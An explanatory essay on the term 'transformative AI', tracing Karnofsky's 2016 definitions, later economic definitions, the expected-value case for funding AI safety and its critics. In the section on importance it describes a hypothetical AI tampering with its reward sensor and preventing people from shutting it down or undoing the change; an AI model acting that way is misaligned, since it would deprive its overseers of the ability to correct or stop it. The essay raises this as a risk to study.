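# Transformative AI as a reason to prioritise safety: the argument and its critics

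## What does "transformative AI" mean?

Transformative AI means possible future artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. Funders and researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with risks from increasingly capable AI systems, have used the term since 2016, and economists have recently adopted it. The term describes the size of the change that AI causes, while most other names for advanced AI describe what a machine can do. A system could therefore qualify without thinking like a person or matching people at everything.

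The term comes from philanthropy. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, was planning to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) explained on its behalf which kind of AI it had in mind. He began by asking, as he did for any cause, how many people a development would affect and how deeply. He then asked what the most significant developments in history had been, and whether anything in the field at hand could compare. He thought nothing could for most of the issues Open Philanthropy worked on, but he saw a serious possibility that AI could.

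He compared transformative AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which he believed had both permanently changed the nature of civilisation. Both also seem to have come largely from new technologies and ideas, which people had to think up. A machine that could do some of that thinking is therefore a more natural candidate for a third such change than a better engine would be.

### Karnofsky's two definitions

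Karnofsky gave a short definition and a long one. In the short one, which he called rough, transformative AI is AI which "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since that leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a more detailed version, under which AI counts as transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

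- AI systems able to do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology, where that technology later wins wide credit as the main driver of a change on the scale of the two revolutions.
- AI systems able to do the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or over half of total world wages, unaided and for about what it costs to employ people.
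- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its centre that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a change itself.

Karnofsky wrote the "unaided" condition as a hypothetical, to set transformative AI clearly apart from the AI of 2016. He did not predict that scientists would stop doing research, and he thought people and machines might well make faster progress together.

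The date in the test about jobs also matters, because it fixes the list of tasks as of 2016. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024), a draft research agenda by three economists, raises the problem that the set of tasks people do keeps changing as machines take some over. This affects any definition based on the share of human tasks that machines can do. Machines have probably already automated more than 80 percent of the work people did in 1800.

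Karnofsky said that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything meeting the long one would quite likely meet the short one. The gap is clearest in the test about jobs, which covers what AI systems could do and at what price, but not whether anyone uses them. So even this definition, which he built around effects, relies partly on ability once it is specific enough to check.

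### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

Karnofsky wanted to classify AI by its potential impact on the world, and he deliberately set aside debates that did not bear on that impact, such as whether a machine might have consciousness or emotions like a person's. To count as transformative, an AI system needs only enough ability to bring about major changes.

Karnofsky compared "transformative AI" with three other terms then in use. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, greatly exceeds human thinking in virtually every domain. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. High-level machine intelligence, a term from surveys of AI researchers, sets a somewhat lower bar, requiring AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical worker. All three definitions compare AI with humans.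 Karnofsky expected that AI meeting any one of them would probably also be transformative, since it could do the tasks behind most jobs.

Transformative AI need not be AGI. An AI system that could read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments to test them, but was useless at most other things, would not be an AGI. It would still be transformative if it sped up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky wanted to include such systems for two reasons. Their benefits and risks could deserve attention even if they differed from those of a superintelligence. They also affected his view of how soon transformative AI might come, because there are more routes to a large effect than to a full copy of human abilities.

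Ten years on, the distinction between AGI and transformative AI has some practical use, because it makes it easier to describe a situation in which the first exists and the second does not. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites several works which argue that current models already qualify as AGI. It also says that a transformation on Karnofsky's scale has not yet happened, and that AI's economic effects have so far disappointed outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing.

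### How large a change

Luke Muehlhauser, also of Open Philanthropy, found that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood the phrase "comparable to the industrial revolution". In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019), he attributed this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to something much smaller. Steam power and factories are usually counted as the first industrial revolution, electricity and the combustion engine as the second, and computing as the third.

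To show how large a change he meant, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human wellbeing and power across recorded history: life expectancy at birth, economic output per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity (a stand-in for technological power in general), and the share of people living in a democracy. He had assembled them for a longer personal study, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* All six are nearly flat for almost three thousand years, then change sharply soon after 1800.

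The figures for output per person, which he took from the economist Brad DeLong, illustrate this. The world average, in 1990 international dollars (which adjust for prices across countries and years), stayed between about 90 and 200 from ancient times until 1800, then reached 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000. Average life expectancy may have changed by about five years over the whole pre-industrial period, and has since risen by about 36.

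Many famous historical events hardly show up on the same charts. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed nearly 10 percent of the world's people and the Second World War nearly 3 percent, yet neither changed the trends for long. The Scientific Revolution and the second and third industrial revolutions did not change them either. He also considered a universal cure for cancer, which would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States and less elsewhere. That would be an enormous benefit, but still far below what he meant by transformative.

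Muehlhauser acknowledged weaknesses in the charts. He found no usable long-run data on happiness or social trust. The series for energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of the West and the East. He assumed for convenience that the industrial revolution caused the bend, but called that assumption "quite plausibly wrong".

Most of the rise in output per person came in the twentieth century, after the arrival of electricity and the combustion engine. Muehlhauser attributes this later growth to the first industrial revolution, when the trend turned sharply upward. Crediting some of it to electricity instead would narrow the gap between the first industrial revolution and its successors. On his account, a fourth industrial revolution would continue the existing growth trend, whereas transformative AI would change the trend again.

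Muehlhauser allowed for the effect to arrive gradually. Open Philanthropy claimed that developments in AI over the next few decades might more or less determine such an outcome in advance. Muehlhauser suggested that the eventual effect of the industrial revolution may have been almost certain by 1810, when most people's lives had barely changed.

The change could also be for the worse. Muehlhauser considered what it would take to cause a "reverse industrial revolution", a catastrophe that returned human wellbeing to its pre-industrial level or below. There is no historical example, so his threshold is a guess. He would start to worry seriously if 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.1 billion people, died within three decades. A worldwide authoritarian government might cause such a reversal with far fewer deaths.

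Transformative AI overlaps with existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, but the two ideas are not the same. Transformative AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and that possibility is central to the case for funding safety work, but it could also make people much richer and healthier. With this in mind, Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme in October 2025 from Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence to Navigating Transformative AI. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) explains that the organisation's AI grants go mainly to reducing risks, and that some people had wrongly concluded from this that it opposed AI development in general.

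### Three levels of transformation

By 2019 other writers were using the term differently from Karnofsky. In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four published definitions and found it unclear what would count as transformative AI under each, or how the definitions related to one another. The political scientist Allan Dafoe had written in 2018 of AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", without specifying what makes a change radical. A definition Gruetzemacher had co-written was based on the share of economically useful work that AI could take over, and it set only a lower bound. Karnofsky's comparison with past revolutions was more specific, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought it was still far from obvious how an advance in AI would produce a change of that size. Business consultants were using "transformative"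 much more loosely, to describe effects of AI that had already begun.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's remedy was to separate several ideas that the word "transformative" combines. They treated practically irreversible change as essential. That condition alone is easy to meet. One of their examples is the QWERTY keyboard layout, which was patented in 1878 and is now almost impossible to replace. So they added two scales. Breadth is how many parts of life a change reaches, and extremity is how large the change is for the time it takes. In the later version of their paper, these yield three levels.

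| Level | What changes | Historical comparison | AI that might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education, in a practically irreversible way | Nuclear weapons and their effect on war | Mass surveillance or drone swarms, with little or no new technology |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Computer systems that people can run by ordinary speech and writing |
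| Radically transformative | As above, and extreme enough to shift the basic measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks |

The middle level is based on the economic concept of a general-purpose technology, which improves over time, spreads through most of the economy, and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and several economists expect AI to be the next such technology. The boundaries between levels are imprecise. For example, an earlier version of the paper had only the upper two levels and placed nuclear power alongside electricity, while the later version uses nuclear weapons to illustrate the narrow level.

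Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "*radically* transformative AI" for what Karnofsky calls transformative AI, and they use the plain term for smaller changes, comparable to those brought by electricity. In a policy paper, "transformative" effects from AI may therefore mean effects on the scale of electricity or of the industrial revolution, which are very far apart on Muehlhauser's charts. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone included the lower category because many people regard change on the scale of the industrial revolution as centuries away or impossible, and they wanted a way to discuss large effects that such people could accept. They also thought policy researchers were neglecting effects the size of electricity's.

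Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave some of AI's problems outside their scheme. They exclude racial and gender bias in image recognition and language systems, for example, because societies have made progress against such bias over the past century, which suggests that it is reversible. This bias is one of what people call present harms, the damage that AI systems already do, along with intrusive surveillance, deepfakes and lost jobs. The scheme does cover surveillance, which they say could irreversibly change policing, privacy and the power of the state using AI that already exists.

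### How the term has spread and split

People who work on AI safety still largely use Karnofsky's wording. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry, *Transformative AI*, still opens with his short definition and contrasts the term with AGI and superintelligence as he did. The term's meaning has changed more as economists have adopted it.

Some later definitions also require the change to be fast. In their 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues credit Karnofsky with a definition in which the transition takes much less time than the earlier revolutions did. Karnofsky wrote in his 2016 post that AI might transform the economy quickly, but he did not make speed part of the definition. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), a collection of essays on the economics of transformative AI, uses the term for technology that could match the industrial revolution's economic effect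 far more quickly.

Another approach is to set a numerical threshold. The 2024 draft lists several candidates: AI that can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs, AI that can replace any remote worker, or growth in world output of at least 30 percent a year, about ten times the average of the industrial age. The three economists doubted that any one indicator would have a sharp boundary. In the working paper that followed, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) nonetheless chose a threshold. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports, they define AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is the part of output that more labour or capital cannot explain, and its growth is economists' usual measure of technical progress.

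Some recent definitions again include what the systems can do. When the same three economists held a conference on the subject in September 2025, they asked participants to assume the kind of AI that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek explain in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that this means millions of systems working at or above the level of the best human minds in virtually all cognitive fields, and much faster. The Digitalist Papers combine the two approaches. The editors' definition, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), requires both a transformation like the industrial revolution and systems that surpass the most capable humans across multiple fields.

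Growiec and colleagues go furthest in this direction. They define transformative AI as AI that lets unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than people, so that putting it to use would fully automate human labour. They then quote Karnofsky's short definition as if it described the same thing. In their model, the total thinking that goes into production is S, which combines human cognitive work H with the work of AI:

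S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

Here β is a weight between 0 and 1, and ω measures how easily either kind of work can replace the other. If ω is negative, production needs both, so S falls to zero without human work however much AI there is, and AI remains a tool. If ω lies between 0 and 1, AI can do everything by itself and human work becomes dispensable. Growiec and colleagues treat the arrival of transformative AI as the move from the first case to the second across all essential tasks.

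Doing every task better than people is a much stricter test of ability than Karnofsky's, and is closer to superintelligence than to his idea. His definition covered AI that could do the tasks behind most 2016 jobs at a competitive price, and also AI that did no ordinary work but changed the world through surveillance or weapons.

Meanwhile, the term has reached a much wider public. Sixteen Nobel laureates signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement released in July. According to Fortune (2026), its signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, in far less time, and urge economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study "the economics of transformative AI".

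People can therefore agree that transformative AI is coming and still expect quite different things. An AI system that tripled productivity growth while people went on doing most of the work would be transformative by the threshold in the 2025 working paper. It would not meet Growiec and colleagues' definition, because people would still have tasks that machines could not do better. Under Karnofsky's short definition, the answer would depend on how long the faster growth lasted and how much it changed the way people live.

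## How does the idea lead to the case for safety work?

Karnofsky turned his definition into a case for funding in a second post of 2016, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He announced there that Open Philanthropy's senior staff would spend more time on these risks that year than on any other cause. He did not number his premises, but they come to five:

1. There is a real chance that transformative AI will arrive within 20 years, which means by 2036.
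2. The stakes are very high, because the best and worst outcomes of such a change lie so far apart.
3. Misuse of transformative AI, or an accident with it, could cause a global catastrophe.
4. Few people are working to reduce those risks.
5. Some useful work is possible now, before the technology exists.

He concluded that a philanthropist able to take large risks should rank this cause very highly.

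That conclusion also depends on a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Open Philanthropy tried to maximise expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares a 1 million dollar grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths with another of the same size that has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing. The two grants have the same expected value, so a funder that follows this rule can reasonably back projects that will probably fail. Open Philanthropy wrote in April 2016 that it would support work more than 90 percent likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. Karnofsky likewise called the AI programme a risk worth taking and did not claim to be confident about the future.

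### The three tests

Open Philanthropy compared causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention and money the problem gets from others, and tractability is how far extra funding would help.

Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, explains that the organisation uses these tests as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness where a direct estimate would be too difficult or error-prone. Neglectedness matters because most causes have diminishing returns, so a cause that others have ignored probably still has cheap opportunities left. In her example, a funder choosing between malaria in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer in the United States should start with malaria, where a dollar saves more lives, and turn to cancer only once the cheap opportunities in malaria have run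 out.

#### Importance

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would lead to an estimate of at least 1 percent. Open Philanthropy had already looked at changes to United States policy that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He thought the stakes of transformative AI were qualitatively higher than those of any such policy issue, and high enough to outweigh a 90 percent chance that it would not arrive in time to matter.

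Karnofsky also compared AI with other developments that might transform the world, including advances in biology, very cheap clean energy, new manufacturing methods and pandemics. Apart from pandemics, which Open Philanthropy already worked on, he did not think most of these were much more likely than transformative AI over the same 20 years. Only AI seemed to him to have rapid recent progress, a plausible path to a transformative technology and no obstacle that anyone could clearly name. Progress in AI might also speed up several of the other developments.

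AI's importance depends on its dangers as well as the size of its effects. Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm overall, but he saw two ways it might cause a global catastrophe. The more familiar was misuse. If AI greatly sped up the development of a powerful technology, an authoritarian government or a terrorist group might obtain that technology. He thought the possible damage was nearly limitless.

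The other was an accident, in which an AI system pursues a goal its designers did not intend. He illustrated this with reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system to maximise a numerical reward. The AI company DeepMind had used it to train a system to play Atari games, with the game score as its reward. A far more capable system acting in the world could get the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it, then keep it by preventing anyone from shutting the system down or undoing the change. Testing might not reveal the problem, because the system might need great sophistication and a lot of real-world data before it could carry out such a plan.

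Karnofsky was less sure about accidents than this example might suggest. He thought a globally catastrophic accident made sense only for certain kinds of AI, not for everything he would count as transformative. An AI system that only proposed hypotheses for chemists to test could transform industry without having any goal of its own to pursue in the world. His rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, since people would take precautions, but that it might still be likely enough to matter a great deal given the stakes. He had also found that researchers disagreed very widely.

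#### Neglectedness

Karnofsky found in 2016 that AI research was a large and growing field, but little of it aimed to reduce these risks. Most of the few organisations working on them had ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, and the staff of these organisations overlapped little with mainstream AI researchers. The largest private funder he knew of, Elon Musk, had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company.

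Karnofsky came to see this lack of interest as an opportunity only later. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalls that when he first encountered the idea in 2007, he guessed that experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned and were not bothering to explain them. As he got to know AI researchers, he came to think that no academic field covered the problem.

Open Philanthropy tested this view by asking 35 AI researchers to talk, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and 25 agreed. Most seemed to have spent little time on the question, and most seemed generally supportive of the plan. A few prominent researchers whom Karnofsky suspected of being highly sceptical declined, so the group may have been less sceptical than the field as a whole. The conversations are better evidence that researchers had neglected the subject than that they would have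 endorsed the argument after studying it.

#### Tractability

Karnofsky's biggest reservation had long been whether anyone could do useful work on these risks so early. He wrote that transformative AI was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away", and that work on such a distant and poorly understood technology could easily be futile.

He still thought two kinds of work were possible. Technical researchers could study how to make AI systems more reliable and easier to understand, and how to stop them from gaming their rewards. Policy researchers could examine different scenarios and how governments and companies should respond to them. But Open Philanthropy's main aim was to increase the number of people able to think about the risks. These people might be useful later even if their early research was not.

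### Which premise carries most weight

The argument depends mainly on how high the stakes are. Karnofsky admitted real doubt about how much anyone could usefully do, but judged that importance and neglectedness outweighed it. He said that most of the importance came from the possibility of transformative AI rather than from lesser developments such as self-driving cars.

The 20-year premise mainly affects how high the cause ranks. If the chance of transformative AI within 20 years had been negligible, Karnofsky would still have kept the cause as a focus area, but with a lower priority than he planned. He thought 20 years was urgent for a philanthropist because research fields and institutions take decades to grow, and a funder that waits for clear signs of danger may be too late to help build them.

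### Why he ranked job loss lower

Karnofsky also considered risks that would come from the widespread use of AI, without any particular accident or misuse. His example was automation. He thought its effects could be highly positive, but that it might also greatly increase inequality and leave many people with worse job prospects. Open Philanthropy was "tentatively less likely" to focus on such risks, and he gave three reasons:

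- They were relatively likely to develop gradually, with opportunities to respond along the way.
- The potential damage was less extreme, and in particular less likely to amount to a global catastrophe.
- They were somewhat less neglected than misuse and accidents.

He added that this ranking could easily change as the organisation learned more. He also said that AI could matter a great deal in surveillance, policing and robotic warfare without being transformative, and that the programme might have the extra benefit of helping in those areas.

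These reasons concern where an additional dollar or hour would do the most good, and they don't imply that job loss is unlikely or unimportant. The reason about extreme damage is the weakest, because a moderate harm that is almost certain to reach a billion people could be worse in expectation than an unlikely catastrophe, and Karnofsky did not put numbers on the comparison. His forecast of gradual change could also prove wrong. People who think that funders neglect the present harms of AI object to this ranking more than to anything else in the post.

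### A worked example

A simple calculation illustrates how the premises fit together. The 10 percent and 1 percent chances of transformative AI come from Karnofsky, and the other numbers are invented. It counts only people alive today and assumes that a catastrophe would kill all of them.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of transformative AI, and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe if it arrives. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.5 percent. With 8 billion people alive, that is 40 million expected deaths. Now suppose that a programme costing 100 million dollars cuts this risk by one part in ten thousand:

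expected lives saved = 0.10 × 0.05 × 8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 4,000

cost per life = 100,000,000 ÷ 4,000 = 25,000 dollars

The result changes in direct proportion to each input, as the table shows.

| Assumption changed | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 25,000 dollars |
| The chance of transformative AI is 1 percent | 400 | 250,000 dollars |
| The programme cuts the risk by one part in a million | 40 | 2.5 million dollars |
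| The programme has a 40 percent chance of raising the risk by as much as it was meant to cut it | 800 | 125,000 dollars |

The last row matters because Karnofsky thought people in this field could easily do harm while trying to do good. Publicity about the risks could lead to exaggerated media coverage, and then to premature regulation, which in 2016 he expected to be unhelpful or worse. Publicity could also turn AI researchers against the whole subject. People paid to study misuse would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible. If a programme is more likely to raise the risk than to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is negative, and higher stakes increase the expected harm.

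The calculation leaves out other factors. AI companies might have done the same work anyway, in which case the money achieved nothing. Karnofsky listed this possibility among his reservations. Safety work might delay the benefits of AI, or it might prevent smaller disasters. Effects on future generations could make the expected benefit vastly larger, but only if those effects last.

The case for safety work can be made without appealing to future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They think this analysis is a better guide for a democracy than longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. One prominent longtermist argument would require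 people today to reduce existential risk even if that took extreme sacrifices, which is more than a democratic government can ask of them.

### Bets on small probabilities

Expected value reasoning can lead to strange conclusions when probabilities are tiny and prizes are enormous. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9 percent chance of ten years, then for a slightly smaller chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each trade looks like a good deal because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for an unimaginably long life but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

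Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize. A timid theory sometimes recommends turning down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. The third kind of theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Expected value reasoning is reckless whenever there is no upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be.

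One response is to stop using decision theory when the values at stake are huge. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a post on the philosophy blog The Splintered Mind, describes the theory as a tool that breaks in such cases and that people can put down without being irrational.

Karnofsky had previously argued against spending money on the basis of reasoning like "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising an enormous reward that almost certainly will not come. He thought the case for AI safety was different because 10 percent is not a tiny probability. He also said he could distinguish a 10 percent probability from smaller ones. For example, he gave no more than a 5 percent chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

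This answers the objection as it applies to the arrival of transformative AI, but less well as it applies to any particular grant. In the worked example, the programme has a one in two million chance of preventing a catastrophe (0.5 percent times one in ten thousand). That is still far larger than the chance in the devil's last offer, and it looks less extreme if a funder considers all safety work together. If a thousand such programmes cut the risk by 10 percent in total, they would have a one in 2,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

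The number of people alive today, about eight billion, is large but fixed, so nobody can keep raising it to compensate for ever smaller probabilities. An argument that counts everyone who might ever live is much more exposed to the paradox. Someone who rejects reckless bets can therefore accept the case based on people alive today and still reject the version based on a vast future.

### Invented inputs

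Another objection is that nobody can reliably estimate the risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster might justify an estimate of existential risk from AI. The first is to use records of similar past events, as insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physical models and thousands of observed small impacts, but AI has no comparable theory. The third is personal judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

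The judgements also differ widely. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median forecasting expert put it at 0.38 percent. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

A good track record would not settle which forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who is just as accurate except that they never give a figure below 1 percent. The second exaggerates rare dangers, perhaps ten-thousandfold. Under a common scoring rule, telling the two apart with confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts. Forecasters could therefore systematically overestimate the risk of extinction without anyone being able to detect it.

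Narayanan and Kapoor aim this criticism at public policy. They accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, which would include a philanthropic funder. But they argue that governments have to justify burdensome restrictions to the people subject to them, and that a guess is a poor way to do so. Karnofsky's estimate would fail that test, since by his own account it drew on many undocumented conversations and he did not expect his post to convince outsiders. The technical advisers he relied on most were three friends, including Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, and he acknowledged the danger of an echo chamber.

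He said he would have lowered his estimate if his advisers had found a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems in AI, or had given lower odds themselves. This is a partial defence, because it makes the number more than a refusal to rule something out, but the estimate is still a judgement that few other people could check.

Uncertainty does not automatically favour inaction either. One reader commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that if the risk is so hard to estimate, they cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. Karnofsky similarly preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios.

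The disagreement between the tournament's forecasts makes a large difference in the worked example. If the overall risk is 0.38 percent, the programme saves a life for about 33,000 dollars, and if it is 3 percent, for about 4,200 dollars. A funder might still consider the programme worthwhile at either price. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar result from the same tournament. On its assumptions, even quite low forecasts imply high spending, provided that sufficiently cost-effective ways to reduce the risk exist.

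The argument is weakest at that proviso. The figure of one part in ten thousand in the worked example has even less evidence behind it than the forecasts do. Nobody has measured how much a grant reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe, and there may be no way to do so. If the true figure is a hundred times smaller, saving each life costs a hundred times more, regardless of the forecasts.

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that averages mislead when someone multiplies several probabilities that are each uncertain by orders of magnitude, because a few very high values can dominate the result. Averages can mislead about a programme's effect in the same way. If a programme is equally likely to cut the risk by one part in a thousand, one in a hundred thousand or one in ten million, its average effect is more than three times the figure in the worked example, but there is a two-in-three chance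 that its real effect is at least ten times smaller than that figure. A funder that maximises expected value should still use the average, but should expect the real effect to fall short of it more often than not. Coefficient Giving suspects that its own models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to lean towards safer grants.

### Can early work help with systems not yet built?

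Karnofsky used to give significant weight to the argument that transformative AI would work so differently from existing AI that early technical research would almost certainly be irrelevant. He changed his mind for two reasons. First, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, the scenario he most wanted to prepare for, its methods were more likely to resemble those of 2016. Second, conversations with researchers persuaded him that a good deal of technical work was worth doing however long the wait. The first reason depends on the 20-year premise, so anyone who rejects that premise should also be more doubtful that early research will help.

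Karnofsky had a more general worry about work that gives no feedback. A charity that distributes medicine can see whether patients recover and adjust, but nobody can run trials on preventing a catastrophe that has not happened. He was once highly skeptical of trying to improve the world mainly through reasoning, without such checks. He became more hopeful after reading about philanthropists who seemed to have succeeded that way. He tried to allow for survivorship bias, the tendency of histories to include successes and omit failures, but a list of remarkable successes cannot show how often such efforts succeed.

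Open Philanthropy's favourite precedents include the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crops, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. These were risky bets, but people could see fairly soon whether a new variety of wheat grew well or a pill prevented pregnancy. By contrast, if safety work prevented an AI catastrophe, it would be hard to tell whether there had ever been any danger.

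On the narrower question of whether the technology would change beyond recognition, evidence from the last ten years mostly supports Karnofsky. The leading AI systems of 2026 are still deep neural networks, the approach whose progress impressed him in 2016, and developers still use reinforcement learning to train them. So researchers who began studying how such systems misbehave were at least studying the right kind of system.

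### The premises in 2026

The 20-year premise now looks much stronger. By 2025 Open Philanthropy's programme page, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called it plausible that AI would outperform people in nearly all intellectual domains "within a decade or two", which is a more demanding standard than transformative AI. "Plausible" is not a probability, so the two statements are hard to compare exactly, but Karnofsky had presented such progress as unlikely, and the later statement treats it as a reasonable expectation.

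Accidents are also less hypothetical. Karnofsky wrote that the risks he described did not apply to the AI of 2016. Companies now let AI agents act on live software and websites, where a system that pursues the wrong goal can do real damage, though nothing close to a global catastrophe. His claim about how high the stakes are has changed least, because it concerns the effects of a transformation that has not yet happened.

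Neglectedness has changed the most. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, an academic chapter, describes how this branch of philanthropy grew from a niche into a mainstream movement in the 2020s, after generative AI became popular. The effort is now much larger than it was in 2016, so an extra dollar probably buys less unless the opportunities have grown as well. Anyone who repeats the 2016 argument today needs to show which kinds of work still lack funding.

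Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* explains that over the past decade the funder has come to give significantly more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, which it found difficult to assess over the medium term. It will also enter a crowded field if the problem is big enough. These changes make the case for AI safety depend even more on the size of the stakes and less on whether the work will succeed.

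Karnofsky's ranking of job loss needs to be reconsidered for similar reasons. Misuse and accidents now get far more attention than they did when he called them the more neglected risks. His expectation that job losses would come gradually also fits poorly with newer definitions of transformative AI that require rapid change. If AI replaced large numbers of workers within a few years, governments would have much less time to respond than he expected.

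## Why would the effects last into the far future?

The worked example in the previous section counted only people alive today. Longtermists also count everyone who might live later. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, assumes that the Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years. Even at a billion people per century, far fewer than now, that comes to 10,000 trillion people. But these future people add to the case for safety work only if what people do now will still affect them, and someone can predict whether the effect will be good or bad. This is the persistence premise, and showing that a change will be very large does not establish it.

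Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, put this objection to an audience of effective altruists. He agreed with them that the long-run future matters most and that AI will probably be one of the most transformative technologies, but he denied that this makes working on AI a good way to influence that future. The wheel, steel, the steam engine and electricity all changed the world, yet it is hard to say what anyone involved early on could have done to improve their long-run effects. He gave the example of an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industry to turn out well for people today, and thought he probably could not have done much about it.

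Garfinkel thinks what matters is whether a situation has leverage, meaning that it could go one way or the other and that the result will last and be foreseeably good or bad. If the effects of the industrial revolution were almost certain by 1810, as Muehlhauser suggests, the Englishman would have had even less leverage, because he could have done little to change them.

People who think AI is different point to three ways its effects could last. It could cause human extinction. It could lead to lock-in, meaning that a set of values or institutions becomes so stable that it survives for a very long time. Or people could have to make choices around the time it arrives that shape all later ones.

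### Extinction and the value of surviving one century

The risk of extinction is the most direct answer to Garfinkel. Extinction would be permanent, and we can judge that it would be bad without forecasting the politics of the year 3000. The risk also distinguishes the present from 1780, when no new machine could have killed everyone.

In the classic argument for why human extinction would be so bad, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of people with a war that kills everyone. He held that the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all future lives. Many people who accept this argument also think the danger is high. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. These beliefs seem to support each other, since a likelier disaster is usually more worth preventing.

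Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows that under a wide range of assumptions they conflict. He starts with a simple model, which he takes from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then the value of each coming century multiplied by the chance that humanity survives it:

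V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20 percent, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

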